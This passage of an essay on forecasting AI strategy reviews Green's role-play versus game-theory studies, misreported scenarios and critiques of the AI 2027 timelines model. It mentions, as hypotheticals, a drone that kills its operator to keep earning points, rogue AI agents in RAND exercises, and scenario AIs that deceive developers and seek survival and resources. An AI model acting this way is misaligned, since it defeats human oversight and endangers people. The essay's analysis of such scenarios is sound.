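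The benchmark contains an error that repeating the questions cannot remove. In the arms control scenarios, models could only cooperate with an agreement or refuse, and two of them refused about 70 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues then repeated three of these questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Repeating the original question would have made the refusal rate more precise but would not have shown that many of the models would propose conditional cooperation if given the option.

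## Forecasting tests of role-playing against game theory

Comparing language models with students or experts shows whether the two groups decide alike, but not whether either would decide as the real parties to a conflict did. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) tested this second question by giving people short, often disguised descriptions of real conflicts and asking them to forecast the decision by choosing from a list of options.

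### How the tests worked

In one conflict, Dutch artists staged a sit-in at the country's main art museum to demand government support for artists who could not sell their work. Forecasters chose from six possible outcomes, and the correct one was that the government gave in. In another conflict, which Green added in a later study, Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates in 1975, leaving less water for Iraq. Both countries were massing troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them to a meeting. The possible outcomes were that Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water, which is what happened.

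Green compared three forecasting methods. To test unaided judgement, he had people with no special knowledge, mostly students, read a description of a conflict and pick the decision they thought most likely. To test game theory, he emailed 558 people, most of them members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 sent forecasts. The respondents could take as long as they liked and skip any conflict.

The role-players were mostly students too. Each read a description of one role, then the description of the conflict, and then met the other players in character. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The two sides had to accept the mediator if they had not agreed within 30 minutes. The group's decision counted as its forecast. If a group ran out of time, its members wrote down what they thought it would have decided.

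Averaged over six conflicts, the role-players matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided judges 28 per cent. Random choice would have matched it 27 per cent of the time.

The game theorists' lead over the unaided judges came almost entirely from one conflict, in which the board of the drug company Upjohn had to decide how to respond when regulators wanted its drug Panalba off the market. The company fought the ban, which the game theorists forecast 84 per cent of the time, the role-players 76 per cent and the unaided judges 34 per cent. The role-players all played members of the same board, and nobody played the regulators or the patients. J. Scott Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left Panalba out, arguing that role-playing is meant for conflicts in which opposing sides interact. (He is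 not the Armstrong who modelled AI races.) On the other five conflicts, the role-players were right 61 per cent of the time, the game theorists 28 per cent and the unaided judges 27 per cent, while chance would give 28 per cent.

Armstrong had a reason for the exclusion, since he had said before Green's study that role-playing should work best when two parties interact, but he made it after seeing the results. The exclusion lowers the role-players' score by 3 points and the game theorists' by 9.

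### Eight conflicts

Some commentators suggested that game theory might do better on other kinds of conflict. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists improved, with 39 per cent of their forecasts correct on the new conflicts, but the role-players got 63 per cent correct. This table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the three new conflicts and the five earlier ones that involved interaction.

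| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
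| Euphrates dam | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The averages cover 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists, 354 by unaided students and 105 from role-plays. (The working-paper version, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), reported 102 forecasts by game theorists and 357 by students, with an average accuracy of 32 per cent for the students.) Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, police educators and conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-playing, the reverse of the actual order.

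The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be one in 256. But a single role-play was wrong 38 per cent of the time on average, and 71 per cent of the time for the artists' sit-in, which is a good reason not to treat one run of a wargame as a forecast. The most common role-play result was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends about ten sessions, half of them using a differently worded description of the situation, and more if the results vary a lot.

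### Why acting it out might help

Armstrong thinks role-playing works because role-players only have to respond to what the other side has just done. Someone who forecasts a negotiation by thinking about it has to predict one side's offer, the other side's reaction, the reply to that reaction, and so on, and an early mistake can make all the later predictions wrong.

Playing a role also puts people under pressures they may not anticipate. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would personally do about the drug Panalba, only 2 per cent would have kept selling it and fought the ban. Of 83 groups that played the board, 76 per cent chose to. In a related experiment by other researchers, 39 per cent of people who played a board member but voted alone would have withdrawn the drug, while none of the groups that met as a board withdrew it.

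If role-playing improves forecasts through interaction, knowing the roles should not be enough to forecast well. Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss two of the conflicts from the decision makers' point of view without acting them out. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) extended the test to nine conflicts. Students who thought about what each party would do were right 33 per cent of the time, and naval postgraduates 31 per cent. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

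Role-plays also used an average of four or five people per forecast, but the pairs in Armstrong's test could talk to each other too, and that didn't help them. A student's summary, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), describes another explanation from the forecasting researcher George Wright, that people have relevant experience of disputes but may notice its relevance only once they are caught up in one. This fits the results about as well as Armstrong's explanation, and either would be a reason to act out a conflict.

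### Were the conflicts fairly chosen?

Green admits that eight conflicts is a small number. The role-players' average lead over the game theorists was 31 percentage points, and the margin of error would be about 10 points if the eight were a random sample of conflicts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The bigger problem is that the conflicts were not chosen at random. Armstrong had warned in 2001 that researchers may pick conflicts because the outcome surprised people, which would make any method based on judgement look bad.

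Armstrong checked for this by comparing conflicts that unaided judges found easy with those they found hard, and role-playing reduced errors by about half in both groups. This check is weak because it cannot detect a bias that affects all the conflicts. Two of the conflicts do show signs of a bias. The students were right about the artists only 5 per cent of the time and about the supermarkets 15 per cent, far below chance, so these outcomes were clearly surprising. But leaving out both conflicts would raise the game theorists' average only to 37 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the role-players.

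A better safeguard is to make the forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Armstrong did this for the football players' dispute, publishing his prediction in July 1982, well before the players went on strike. Role-plays of the dispute led to a strike 60 per cent of the time, while only 27 per cent of the unaided forecasts predicted one. One such success is encouraging, but it would take many more to rule out biased selection.

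The lists of options are another concern. Green and Armstrong wrote six of the eight lists after the conflicts were over, so they could be sure that each included something close to the real decision. A forecaster working on a live conflict might leave out what eventually happens. The lists could also influence the role-players, because Green told them beforehand that they would have to match their decision to one of the options.

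Forecasts can also be useful without being exactly right. Green asked five people to rate from 0 to 10 how useful each option would have been as a forecast. The role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 and the game theorists' 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for random choices.

### Did the game theorists use game theory?

In the first study, the game theorists spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, including reading time, and Green did not pay them. Four others declined because they thought the descriptions contained too little information. Armstrong replies that the design favoured the game theorists, since they were volunteers who knew that Green would publish their names. Game theorists who spent more than 40 minutes were right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those who spent up to 25 minutes. Those with more than ten years' experience were no more accurate than those with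 less than five. These results do not show how well game theorists would forecast if they had a month and a research budget.

The game theorists may also have used little game theory. Green had five economics students rate their explanations from 0 to 10 for signs that they had applied it, and the average was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the rest, but chance could easily account for the difference. In 2005 Green acknowledged that there was no evidence that any of them had built a formal model. The studies therefore test the judgement of game theorists rather than the accuracy of game models like those of the AI race. They give officials a reason to be wary when a game theorist predicts China's next move after reading a briefing.

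Some game theorists told Green that forecasting was an unfair test. One wrote that the best the theory can do is "to explain some phenomena". Erev, Roth and colleagues distinguish showing that a theory is false, which may take only one well-chosen example, from measuring how useful it is. According to the student's summary, the economist Gary Bolton also objected that designing a role-play already takes some knowledge of game theory. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that these concerns did not threaten his conclusion.

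The strength of this objection depends on what the model is used to claim. A proof that mutual restraint can be an equilibrium holds whether or not game theorists can forecast strikes. But other game theorists do recommend the theory for prediction. Green quotes a textbook in which Dixit and Skeath say it can be used to foresee what decision makers will do. Anyone who uses a model to say what Washington or Beijing will do is making a forecast, and it is fair to ask how accurate such forecasts have been.

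### Analogies and a computer model

Like role-playing, a method called structured analogies has beaten unaided judgement on these conflicts. Experts list similar conflicts they know of, rate how similar each one is, and say which option its outcome most resembles. Somebody else then uses a fixed rule to turn their answers into a forecast. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), reports that experts were right 45 per cent of the time with this method, compared with about a third without it. Expertise alone added little in a separate comparison, described in INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, where experts were right 32 per cent of the time and students 29 per cent.

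Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, found that accuracy rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That is about as accurate as role-playing, though the conflicts for which experts have close analogies may be easier to forecast. Nobody has direct experience of a close analogy to an agreement to pause AI.

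The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has a much better reported record with a computer model based partly on game theory. Experts estimate what each faction wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares, and the program calculates how the factions will bargain and where they will settle. The best-known figure for its accuracy, about 90 per cent, comes from a 1995 article by Stanley Feder of the CIA, who had worked with the agency's version of the model. Feder also found that the agency's ordinary analyses were right about as often, though less precise. The CIA's questions were therefore evidently much easier to get roughly right than Green's, so the 90 per cent can't be compared with the 31 per cent for Green's game theorists. Someone independent would have to try both methods on the same conflicts to find out which is better.

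Few people have run such comparisons. In 2005 Green knew of none for conflicts except his own and Armstrong's, and the two also ran the later studies of analogies and role thinking. An independent replication, ideally by researchers who expect game theory to forecast better, would add more evidence than another study by Green and Armstrong.

### Would it work for AI strategy?

Green and Armstrong have recommended their methods for much larger problems. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* expresses the hope that political and military leaders are using them. But only one of the eight conflicts, the Euphrates dispute, was between states. The role-players got nine out of ten predictions right on it and the game theorists got six out of eight, which was role-playing's smallest lead in any of the conflicts.

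A negotiation between the United States and China over a pause has some of the features that Armstrong considers favourable to role-playing. Two main parties are in conflict over a large change, and there are few similar events to learn from. But many companies and governments could also affect the result, and Armstrong found no advantage for role-playing when many parties were involved. For example, mock conventions at an American university from 1936 to 1984 picked the right presidential candidate in eight of 12 cases, as often as opinion polls did.

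AI conflicts would also last much longer. Green's role-players had to reach one decision, usually within about an hour, whereas an AI agreement would involve years of decisions that depend on each other. If a role-play had a 62 per cent chance of getting each of five successive decisions right, it would get all five right only 9 per cent of the time. That is still far better than chance, but role-playing is more useful for forecasting how Beijing would respond to an opening offer than whether the agreement would survive until 2035.

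Role-playing is harder to use for forecasting decisions about new technology because the situation is harder to describe accurately. A student can play a nurses' negotiator convincingly because most people understand wanting a pay rise, and Green could write a description of the dispute that a negotiator confirmed was fair. Nobody can yet describe as reliably what AI will be able to do in 2030 or how well inspectors could detect a secret project. If the description is wrong, the players may respond realistically to a situation that never arises.

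The results also apply better to AI wargames like Intelligence Rising, in which rival teams respond to each other as Green's role-players did, than to RAND's Day After exercises. Those exercises have no opponent, so they lack the interaction that seems to have made role-playing accurate.

Nobody can yet score a forecast about superintelligence, but many smaller decisions about AI are settled within months. Researchers could have groups role-play a dispute over chip exports or a negotiation over safety testing, publish the results before the real outcome is known, and see how often the role-plays predicted it. Repeated failure would be a strong reason to doubt that role-plays can forecast a crisis over superintelligence, though success would not prove that they can.

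No comparable test seems to have included narrative scenarios. The grades for *AI 2027* show how close one story came to events, but not whether role-players or game theorists would have done better on the same questions. Researchers could easily adapt Green's procedure by giving writers the page about the Euphrates dam, asking for the most plausible continuation, and recording whether it ends with a war, a bombed dam or more water for Iraq.

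## Cases where one kind of result was taken for another

Most people who hear about a scenario, wargame or model read only a headline, quotation or footnote and never see how it was made. They can easily mistake an imagined event for a real one, or an assumption for a finding.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone whose job was to destroy missile sites. A human operator had the final say over each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator when he refused permission. Its trainers then taught it not to kill the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower he was using instead. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, put the story on its website, and news outlets picked it up, including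 The War Zone in *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test*.

No test had taken place. Tuquero (2023) reports in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* that the Society published a correction on 2 June, in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told reporters the same, according to Task & Purpose. By then the story had spread widely, and an Instagram video posted on the day of the correction still presented it as fact.

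The speaker said that he made the original mistake. His story was also easy to believe because it was structured like a real test report, with a failure, a fix and then a new failure. He could have prevented the confusion by starting with "Imagine a drone that...".

Hamilton added that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He was partly right. If a drone gains points only for destroying targets, loses none for killing its operator, and learns that the operator is stopping it, then attacking the operator is its best move. That is a claim of implication, which can be checked by reasoning alone. Whether real training would produce a drone that learns this before its developers notice is an empirical question, which a thought experiment can't answer. The news stories made it look as though the Air Force had answered it.

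### An attack that RAND wrote

RAND researchers wrote the attack by rogue AI agents into the script of their Robot Insurgency exercises. The exercises are therefore not evidence that such an attack is likely, and anyone who cites them as a warning that one is coming is treating an assumption of the exercises as a result.

Smith and colleagues do not make that claim, though some of their wording makes the mistake easier. The cover title ends with "Robot Insurgency Scenario", but the heading of the main text leaves out "Scenario" and continues with "After-Action Report", so a reader who sees only the heading might think the insurgency had happened. They also call each crisis in the series a "signpost" on the path to transformative AI, which sounds like a prediction that events will go that way.

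A premise is harder to spot when it underlies something participants said. Participants in RAND's exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the AI had spread in the scenario. If RAND had written that the AI agents controlled only 200 servers in one country, the participants would probably have been more hopeful. A journalist or official who reports the participants' view without mentioning the AI's spread turns RAND's assumption into an expert judgement that governments would be helpless.

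Putting the premise first would be safer: "RAND asked participants to imagine that rogue AI agents had already spread around the world. Many thought it might then be too late to respond." A reader who shortens this to the second sentence will notice that "then" refers to something.

RAND runs the exercises partly because it expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises. Every exercise begins with a crisis, so even hundreds of them could not show that this expectation is correct.

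### A game taken for confirmation

In March 2025 Axios wrote that the Intelligence Rising project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. A game can validate a worry only if it could have come out differently, and its designers made racing the default for companies. Suppose a reader is 60 per cent confident that competition will make real companies reckless. If players would race in 95 per cent of games when that view is right and in 90 per cent when it is wrong, seeing them race in one game should raise that confidence only to 61 per cent.

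Axios made the claim, but the game's designers contributed to it. Their paper, which Axios quotes, reports that a race between technology companies "generally emerges". That wording suggests the players produced the race, when the rules accounted for much of it. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, also told Axios that the race depends heavily on who governs the United States, and that current events were bearing this out. He may well be right about American politics, but a reader cannot tell whether he learned this from the games or from the news.

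Gruetzemacher hoped to show the game to members of the Trump administration to help them realise that AI development needs some coordination. That is a reasonable use of a game, but it is different from testing whether coordination is needed, because he had already concluded that it was.

Axios could have written, "In a game about an AI race, people playing technology companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves." That wording keeps the most interesting result and leaves open whether real companies do the same.

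### The year in *AI 2027*

Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive by 2027. According to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), the title "suggested a clear takeaway" that it would. When Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that his group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario was published, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied "bro what". On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median.

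A forecaster's median is the date by which they think AGI is 50 per cent likely to have arrived, and it can be well after their most likely year. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 16 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later years. Their most likely year is 2027 and their median is 2029. They think it is 70 per cent likely that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

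In January 2026 several newspapers mixed up different kinds of result when reporting on AI Futures Project's timelines. A Guardian story, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The group replied to this and similar articles in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that some articles implied it had been confident about 2027, and that several compared its old most likely year with a new median. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo dates that the group's website had calculated from the assumptions of his co-author Eli Lifland. The group included The Independent in its complaint, although that newspaper had quoted Kokotajlo saying that when the AI 2027 scenario came out, his timelines were longer than 2027.

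Kokotajlo had changed his mind, as the newspapers reported. In April 2025 his median forecast for AGI was 2028, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. That is a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from the middle of 2027 instead makes the delay look like three and a half years.

The group may have contributed to the mistake. It has admitted that it did not report its old medians very prominently, though they were not secret. In a discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo pointed to the first footnote on the front page, where the group had explained that its median was somewhat later than the scenario and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". Alexander was more direct in his launch post for Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the group really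 thought things would move so fast, answered "Sort of no", and suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about an 80 per cent chance that events would go more slowly.

The main text gave a different impression. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also described AI's progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". Few readers would notice that this phrase referred to how quickly AI would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything, not to when this would start. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* quotes one of the scenario's authors calling it "a conservative position", which is hard to reconcile with Alexander's description.

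The year 2027, the project's most prominent number, was also partly a leftover from an earlier draft. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing, and moved to 2028 about two months before publication. Alexander said they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

Lifland defended the approach in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), arguing that a vague statement is more likely to be true but that working through a specific one is valuable even if it is probably wrong. He added that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. The *Inference* reviewer, who also expects fast progress, thought the story's concreteness hid how unsure its writers were. Lifland's 80 per cent interval for the time needed to overcome one obstacle to a superhuman programmer was two weeks to 18 months,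 and his interval for making such an AI fast and cheap enough was one month to four years.

Events in a story have to happen at some time, and a scenario without dates would be much harder to check. But the writers could have printed the odds next to the dates. Footnotes are a poor place for them, partly because they get lost when people copy the text. On launch day or soon after, a reader called Manuel posted the front-page summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, with permission but without its footnotes. Readers there saw "best guess" and nothing about medians.

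Even the November 2025 note is easy to misread, because "most likely year" sounds like "it will most likely happen that year". The group could have avoided the problem by writing "We think this will probably take longer" under the title, which readers can understand without knowing statistics. Every author whose median was later than 2027 believed this.

### A story about 2028 and a fall in share prices

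On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. The scenario, written as a report from the future, describes AI replacing so many office workers that unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent, borrowers default and share prices collapse. The next day the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 800 points. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis takes the market down*, called the scenario the primary reason for the selling and noted that Citrini and Shah had clearly stated it was not a prediction.

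There were other possible causes. TheStreet Pro's *More than Citrini beyond cybersecurity and what to do now* reports that the financial media spent most of that Monday blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs, although its writer thought fear of AI mattered more. Citrini was not the only source of that fear. Earlier in the month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay warning office workers about their jobs, which had 85 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026). Investors had also been selling software shares for months. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) reports that the S&P 500's software and services index had fallen more than 30 per cent since October, and most of that fall must have come before Citrini's story.

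Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more careful than DePorre, suggesting that this might be the first AI-related market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The timing and the accounts of people in the market make it likely that the story led some investors to sell, but not that it caused most of the fall. A researcher could better estimate the story's effect by comparing the share prices of companies it named with those of similar companies it left out.

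Selling shares after reading a scenario is not necessarily a mistake either. Suppose shares would lose 40 per cent of their value in the crisis it describes, and an investor who had never considered that crisis now gives it a 3 per cent chance. The investor should value shares about 1.2 per cent lower, while still being 97 per cent sure that the crisis won't happen. Nick Ferres, an investment manager quoted by Reuters, advised taking the story "seriously, not literally", which is compatible with a modest fall in prices. It would be a mistake to treat the story as a forecast, or to treat a fall that the story helped to cause as evidence that the forecast was coming true.

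The disclaimer was accurate but gave investors little information. "This is not a prediction" fits a crisis with a 1 per cent chance and one with a 30 per cent chance, and an investor should respond very differently to the two. A rough probability, even a wide range, would have been more useful and would have given critics something to dispute besides the plot. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as an attack on the story's grasp of economics. That is a sensible response, because the scenario's central step, a spiral of layoffs with "no natural brake", is a claim that economists can examine. Showing that the step is weak makes the crisis less likely, but how much less depends on how likely it was before.

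### A scenario in a footnote

Scholars sometimes cite scenarios too. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries make themselves less safe when they drop AI regulation to win a race. For the near future he draws on data, such as the performance gap between American and Chinese AI, which fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. For the long term he writes that competition over AGI creates incentives that "systematically undermine safety", and that deregulation removes the tools needed to keep AI under human control. His footnote to the second claim cites the scenario *AI 2027*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

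Abiri uses the scenario more carefully than that summary suggests. He cites it as "illustrating" two points, which a story can do. One is that leaked model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) can eliminate a safety advantage. This is a claim about what is possible, and the theft in *AI 2027* shows one way it could happen.

His other point is that the opportunity for arms control shrinks as a race speeds up, which pushes governments towards coercion. This is a claim about what tends to happen, and one story cannot support it. *AI 2027* does not clearly illustrate it either. In October 2027, OpenBrain's less worried researchers and executives argue that a last-minute treaty is unlikely, but they think the same of sabotaging the Chinese project. In the slowdown ending, the United States and China sign a treaty the following year, so a scholar could also cite the scenario to argue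 that racing leaves time for diplomacy.

Abiri is less careful in the main text than in the footnote. In the main text, he writes that "the evidence reveals" that racing without rules makes security threats worse at each time horizon, including the long term. The footnote's sources for the long term are arguments and a story, so a reader who skips the footnote may think somebody has observed what happens when countries race to AGI. He could have written that the evidence covers the near term and that, for the long term, several writers argue that racing would make control harder and one scenario depicts this.

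## Using the methods together

While writing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project also ran tabletop exercises and built quantitative models of AI progress. These models forecast, for example, how many chips each company will have and when AI will reach a given ability. Unlike game models of the AI race, they don't involve anyone choosing a strategy.

### What each part changed

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland worked on the story and its research supplements side by side for months. After publication, they tried to remember how the parts had influenced each other. The forecast of computing power had the most direct effect, because they copied its results into the story. An early supplement on AI goals led them to give the story's AIs goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as survival and gaining resources. Their takeoff model, which covers the period from automated coding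 to superintelligence, helped them choose the story's milestones and how much AI speeds up research at each one. The security supplement mostly confirmed that China could probably steal OpenBrain's model.

The timelines model forecasts when AI will automate coding. The finished version did not change the story's dates. The story's year came from Kokotajlo's original median estimate, which drew partly on a crude early version of the model, and later modelling helped move that median later.

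The influence of the exercises is harder to trace. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes them as helpful for the group's thinking about how AGI might go, which is too general to link any scene to a particular game. Hundreds of people reviewed drafts of the text, but Lifland thinks almost none of them looked at the write-up of the timelines model.

### The dispute over the timelines model

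AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* predicts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods projects forward METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete. The forecasters started from 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45 per cent weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

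The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) showed that this curve reaches infinity at the same date wherever it starts, because the doubling times (4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on) never add up to more than 45 months. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was the ability to do tasks that take a person ten working years. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the curve reaches that threshold in about 37 months if it starts at 15-minute tasks, and in about 45 months if it starts at 15-nanosecond tasks.

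In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project argued that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is a reasonable defence of the curve, but the forecast still depends heavily on the first doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The forecasters' range for the first doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, which would put the point where the curve becomes infinite 25 to 90 months away.

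Past data cannot show which growth curve is right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the data about equally well. One predicted that AI would be able to do tasks of infinite length by 2030, and the other predicted tasks a few months long. The AI Futures Project, which liked this demonstration, said it relied more on conceptual arguments. One such argument is that an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have no upper limit on the length of task it could do, so growth in task length must at some point become faster than exponential.

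Other problems were plain mistakes. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI tools in 2022 had made research slower than it would have been without them. The group traced this to a bug. The model assumed that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between, the code used 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later, and the group admits that it would have caught the mistake if it had run titotal's test before publishing.

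The group preferred its other method, which starts from the date when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The write-up fits a curve to past scores, but *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* notes that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The group defended adjusting the fitted dates by judgement and agreed that it should have explained this more clearly.

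Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found problems, and the group found a few more itself. Correcting them all moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to 30. The group paid each critic $500.

The group had also published a graph of a curve that runs through METR's data and reaches a superhuman coder in early 2027. The curve did not come from the model, but Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited new test results close to it as support for the forecast. The group later found a coding error in the curve as well, and apologised. It argues that the graph understated its case, because the model's central path rose more slowly in 2025 and the new results would have been well above that path. Results that far above the path would be evidence of fast progress, but they would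 also suggest that the path was wrong.

AI Futures Project has since replaced the model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it projects less help from AI before that point.

### Support or authority?

The timelines model did little to produce the story's date, so it could support that date only as a check. Kokotajlo has said the group would have rewritten the story if it had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. But the group did not say beforehand what result would count as failure. The corrected figure of 30 per cent would presumably have passed too, and perhaps 15 per cent would have. The model therefore supports only the claim that 2027 was worth taking seriously.

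Many readers probably took more from it than that. titotal suspects that *AI 2027* spread partly because it combined a compelling story with seemingly rigorous research. Lifland has acknowledged that Alexander and others sometimes cited the supplements' length as a reason to take the scenario seriously. But a supplement about coding speed, however long, is not evidence that an AI would deceive its developers.

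The group's main defence is that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, and that judgement combined with a flawed model is better than judgement alone. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that being caught unprepared could do much more harm than preparing too early, and that there are probably no good plans that work whatever AI does. Those are good reasons to plan for early AGI, but a rough guess would be enough to justify some planning. A formal model can also do harm if it makes a guess look like a measurement. Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, for example, repeatedly projected that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

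The group has added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add such a disclaimer because he feared it would make some readers dismiss the forecast as useless.

The forecast of computing power supported the story, because the story's figures came from it. The timelines model mostly made a year that Kokotajlo had already chosen seem more authoritative, although it also changed his mind about that year.

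### "Is the world in equilibrium?"

The AI Futures Project also uses game theory while writing its scenarios. When it checks for incentives that actors fail to follow, it is in effect checking whether the world is in equilibrium. A game modeller would make almost the same check, but would first write down each player's options and payoffs. A story writer usually has no such list, and can make nearly any decision look self-interested by choosing the interests afterwards. For example, if a president in a story signs an unpopular treaty, the writer can add that she wanted to be remembered as a peacemaker. Listing each actor's aims before writing the scene would make the test stricter.

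A story can also pass the test without being likely. A Stag Hunt has two equilibria, so a story in which both countries race and a story in which both hold back would each pass.

The AI Futures Project sometimes uses "equilibrium" more loosely. *AI 2040* describes "the equilibrium" as countries banning the training practices that most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe. The LessWrong critic who asked whether this was really a deal objects that it only helps powerful countries see where to apply force. To show that this is an equilibrium in the strict sense, *AI 2040* would have to explain why an outvoted country would obey instead of training in secret.

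The AI Futures Project says its exercises produce stories that are roughly in equilibrium, because each participant follows the incentives of their assigned role. But people can follow their incentives and still regret their choices, especially when they move in secret and under time pressure. In the invented run about the electricity reading, the American player would probably have called Beijing if she had known what her silence would lead to. Players also overlook good moves, as many did in the online race for £2. Exercises are better at showing that a story is out of equilibrium, since a player who notices an advantageous move that the writer missed can make it.

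One reader of the group's post thought the test was of little use with leaders like Donald Trump. To this reader, Trump's tariffs and chip export policies seemed to follow ego or whim. The reader was sure that American policy would change if Xi Jinping mocked Trump on television for being timid about AI, even though neither country's interests would have changed. The reader would treat a country as a rational actor only if it had consistently behaved like one.

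The post had already allowed for some of this in a footnote, which says that actors may fail to serve their own interests through ignorance or poor coordination, and that a writer should state the reasons if a world is out of equilibrium. A writer can therefore have a president start a trade war out of pride, provided the story says so. Readers can then argue about whether the president would do it, but the story doesn't tell them how often presidents do such things. Plan A's wise America is another explicit departure from equilibrium.

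### Counting one premise three times

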